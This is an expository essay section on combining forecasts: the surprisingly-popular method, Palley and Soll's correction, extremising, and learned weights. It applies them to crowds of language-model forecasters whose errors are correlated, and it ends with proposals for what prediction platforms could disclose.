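### Asking what other people will say

After people have made their forecasts, an organiser can still recover some of their private information by asking each of them to predict the average of the others' forecasts. Palley and Soll developed a correction that uses these predictions in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* (2019).

In the earlier example of economic growth, public evidence pointed to 2% and the economists' private estimates averaged 4%, very close to the truth. Their honest forecasts averaged only 3% because each economist gave the public evidence and her private estimate equal weight. An economist who forecasts 3% expects her colleagues' private estimates to average 3%. She knows that they too will give the public 2% equal weight, so she predicts that their forecasts will average 2.5%.

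The forecasts are higher than the economists expected of one another, which shows that their private information points upward. Palley and Soll's simplest correction adds this gap to the average:

corrected forecast = 3% + (3% − 2.5%) = 3.5%

This removes half the error. If *w* is the weight each economist gives her private estimate, a full correction would add the gap divided by *w*, here 0.5/0.5 = 1 point, and arrive at 4%. Organisers seldom know *w*, but it can't be more than 1, so adding the gap once never overshoots in this model. *Neutral Pivoting* (2024) develops a stronger version of the correction.

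The method fails if people don't realise which information they share. Suppose the car analysts who relied on one faulty trade report each believed that nobody else had seen it. Their forecasts average 442,500 cars, but they might expect their colleagues' forecasts to average only 420,000. The correction would then raise the combined forecast to 465,000, even further from the true figure of 400,000. The method also fails if forecasters can see the aggregate. If a platform displays a community prediction of 3%, everyone will predict that the others' average is 3%, and the gap between the actual and predicted averages disappears.

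Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed a related method for choosing between answers in *A Solution to the Single-Question Crowd Wisdom Problem* (2017). It picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than the crowd predicted. Suppose we ask 100 people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Sixty say yes, because it is a large and famous city, and they expect 80% of people to agree. The other 40 say no, because they know or suspect that it isn't, but they realise that many people will think it is and expect about 68% to say yes. The average prediction is 75% yes. Only 60% say yes, so "no" is surprisingly popular, and it is correct, because the capital is Harrisburg.

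To see why this works, suppose everyone understands that 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital and 60% would if it weren't. People who are unsure which is true will predict a share between 60% and 90%. If Philadelphia is the capital, the actual share of 90% will be above the average prediction. If it isn't, the actual share of 60% will be below it, so the method gives the correct answer, no, even though most people said yes.

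The method is harder to apply to forecasting than to geography because it relies on a minority who know something and also know that others don't, and for many future events no such minority exists. It may not suit language models well either. *Beyond Majority Voting*, a 2025 paper on combining their answers, describes the method as theoretically weaker than a majority vote in the paper's setting and reports that its own three methods nearly always beat both.

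The LEAP panel on AI progress has already been asked what share of its members would choose each scenario, which is half of the information these methods need. If members also stated their own choice, the organisers could see which scenario was surprisingly popular. But they would have to wait years to check whether this had improved the forecast.

### Extremising and why it backfires on copies

Extremising pushes an average forecast away from 50%. Suppose two people start from even odds, find different evidence, and each conclude that an event is 70% likely. Their combined evidence supports a forecast above 70%, because each person's estimate leaves out what the other found. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) credits this argument to a 2014 paper by Baron and colleagues, along with a second reason to extremise. A person whose forecast should be 98% can err much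 further down than up, so careless mistakes pull the average towards the middle.

The calculation uses odds, so a forecast of 70% becomes 7 to 3. If *k* independent forecasters all reach 70% from an even prior, the combined odds are (7/3)^*k*. The table shows the combined forecast that ten forecasts of 70% justify, depending on how many independent forecasters the ten are equivalent to.

| Independent forecasters | Combined forecast |
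|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 1.4 | 77% |
| 2 | 84% |
| 5 | 98.6% |
| 10 | 99.98% |

Ten copies of a language model with an effective number of 1.4 therefore justify a forecast of about 77% rather than near certainty. Using the effective number as *k* is only a rule of thumb, because it comes from the variance of errors, but it shows how much the justified forecast depends on independence. If all ten forecasts are effectively one forecast and the true chance is 70%, publishing 99.98% gives an expected Brier score of 0.30, which is worse than the 0.21 from publishing 70% and the 0.25 from answering 50%.

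Extremising can also move a forecast in the wrong direction when the starting point isn't 50%. Suppose similar bills pass 20% of the time, and two people with different evidence both put this one at 30%. Each person's evidence raises the chance above 20%, and combining it justifies a forecast of about 42%. Extremising away from 50% would instead lower the forecast to about 16%.

Peng and colleagues describe a model, published by Satopää and colleagues in 2014, that controls the strength of the push with a single number. A 2016 model from the same line of research relates the right strength to how much the forecasters' information overlaps. Organisers can estimate the strength from resolved questions. For AI crowds, the forecasts may need pulling back instead, because copies of a model that agree with one another are often already too confident. Li and colleagues moved their panel's average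 towards 30%, by half the distance if it was higher and by a fifth if it was lower, so that 70% became 50%. They chose these values on the Polymarket questions, but the same values also improved the Brier score on FutureX, from 0.221 to 0.201.

### Learning weights from past errors

A program can learn how much weight to give each forecaster if it has enough resolved questions. Douven trained two such programs on the forecasts of 15 models for 160 earlier questions, then tested them on 94 newer ones whose outcomes could not have been in any model's training data.

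| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Plain mean of 15 models | 0.313 |
| Small neural network | 0.264 |
| Answering 50% every time | 0.250 |
| Logistic regression | 0.241 |

Logistic regression, the simpler of the two programs, produced the weights mentioned earlier, which correlated with independence of error (0.48) but not with accuracy (−0.08). Nine of the 15 weights were negative, so the program lowered its own forecast when one of those nine models gave a high probability. A model that forecasts badly can still be useful in this way if it makes mistakes that the others don't.

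Logistic regression did much better than the plain mean, but only 0.009 better than answering 50% on every question, which requires no forecasts from the models. It beat the plain mean on just 46 of the 94 questions, so its advantage came from a minority of questions on which it did much better. The weights may also be unreliable, because some models could have memorized the outcomes of the 160 training questions. Such a model would make unusual errors on those questions, and they would differ from its errors on new ones.

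Peng and colleagues used far more data: forecasts by 70 AI systems on ForecastBench, in 16 groups whose members had all answered at least 1,000 of the same items. In each group they set aside the most accurate system and combined the weaker ones in pairs. Of the 1,121 pairs, 6% matched or beat the best system in their group with equal weights, and 28% did with learned weights. Larger teams added little. At least one team of weaker systems matched the best system in 11 of the 16 groups with teams of two, in 12 with teams of three, and in 11 with teams of four and of five.

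This is good evidence that learned weights can beat equal ones, but weaker evidence that a developer could pick a winning pair in advance. Each group had about 70 pairs on average, and the researchers identified the winners by their scores on the test questions. The main experiment also split items at random, so items about the same events could appear in both the training and test sets. Learned weights are most useful when questions resolve quickly and the same forecasters keep answering. An organiser with 30 resolved questions and 15 forecasters would do better with a plain average.

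### What platforms should publish

Readers can adjust for shared error only if they know who produced each forecast. Suppose 200 people give an event a 40% chance on average and 800 bots give it 70%. The unweighted mean is 64%. If the errors of any two people have a correlation of 0.2 and those of any two bots have a correlation of 0.7, the people together are as informative as about 4.9 independent forecasters and the bots as about 1.4. If people and bots are equally accurate individually and the two groups' errors are unrelated, the best weighted average gives the people about 77% of the weight, and the forecast is about 47%.

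Separate human and AI aggregates would let readers make this adjustment themselves and see when the two disagree. The human aggregate may still include answers that people took from a chatbot, so a platform could also ask forecasters whether they used AI and which model. Some wouldn't answer honestly, and users of commercial forecasting tools may not know which models those tools run on.

Begin and colleagues suggest that markets consider disclosing which models trade on them. A model's name is useful, but the fact-checking experiment found that it doesn't establish how different the model's mistakes are from those of other models. Disclosure should therefore also cover each forecaster's search service and instructions, and whether it could see a market price. Publishing each forecaster's past forecasts would be better, because outsiders could then measure directly how similar the forecasts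 are. Companies that sell forecasts may refuse, since competitors could use the records to imitate them.

Begin and colleagues also propose that platforms monitor the effective number of forecasters. Publishing it next to the actual number would show readers that 1,000 bots may carry only as much information as fewer than two independent ones. But platforms should never publish it without a measure of accuracy, because random answers raise it. Llama's effective number was highest (3.4 for ten copies) at a temperature of 1.5, which reduced its accuracy.

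Jo and colleagues found that the number also depends on the analyst's baseline and comparison group. A label that gave only "effective number: 1.4" would therefore imply too much precision. A more useful label would state the range of estimates under different assumptions, the number of resolved questions behind them, how the analyst allowed for luck and question difficulty, and which forecasters were in the comparison group.
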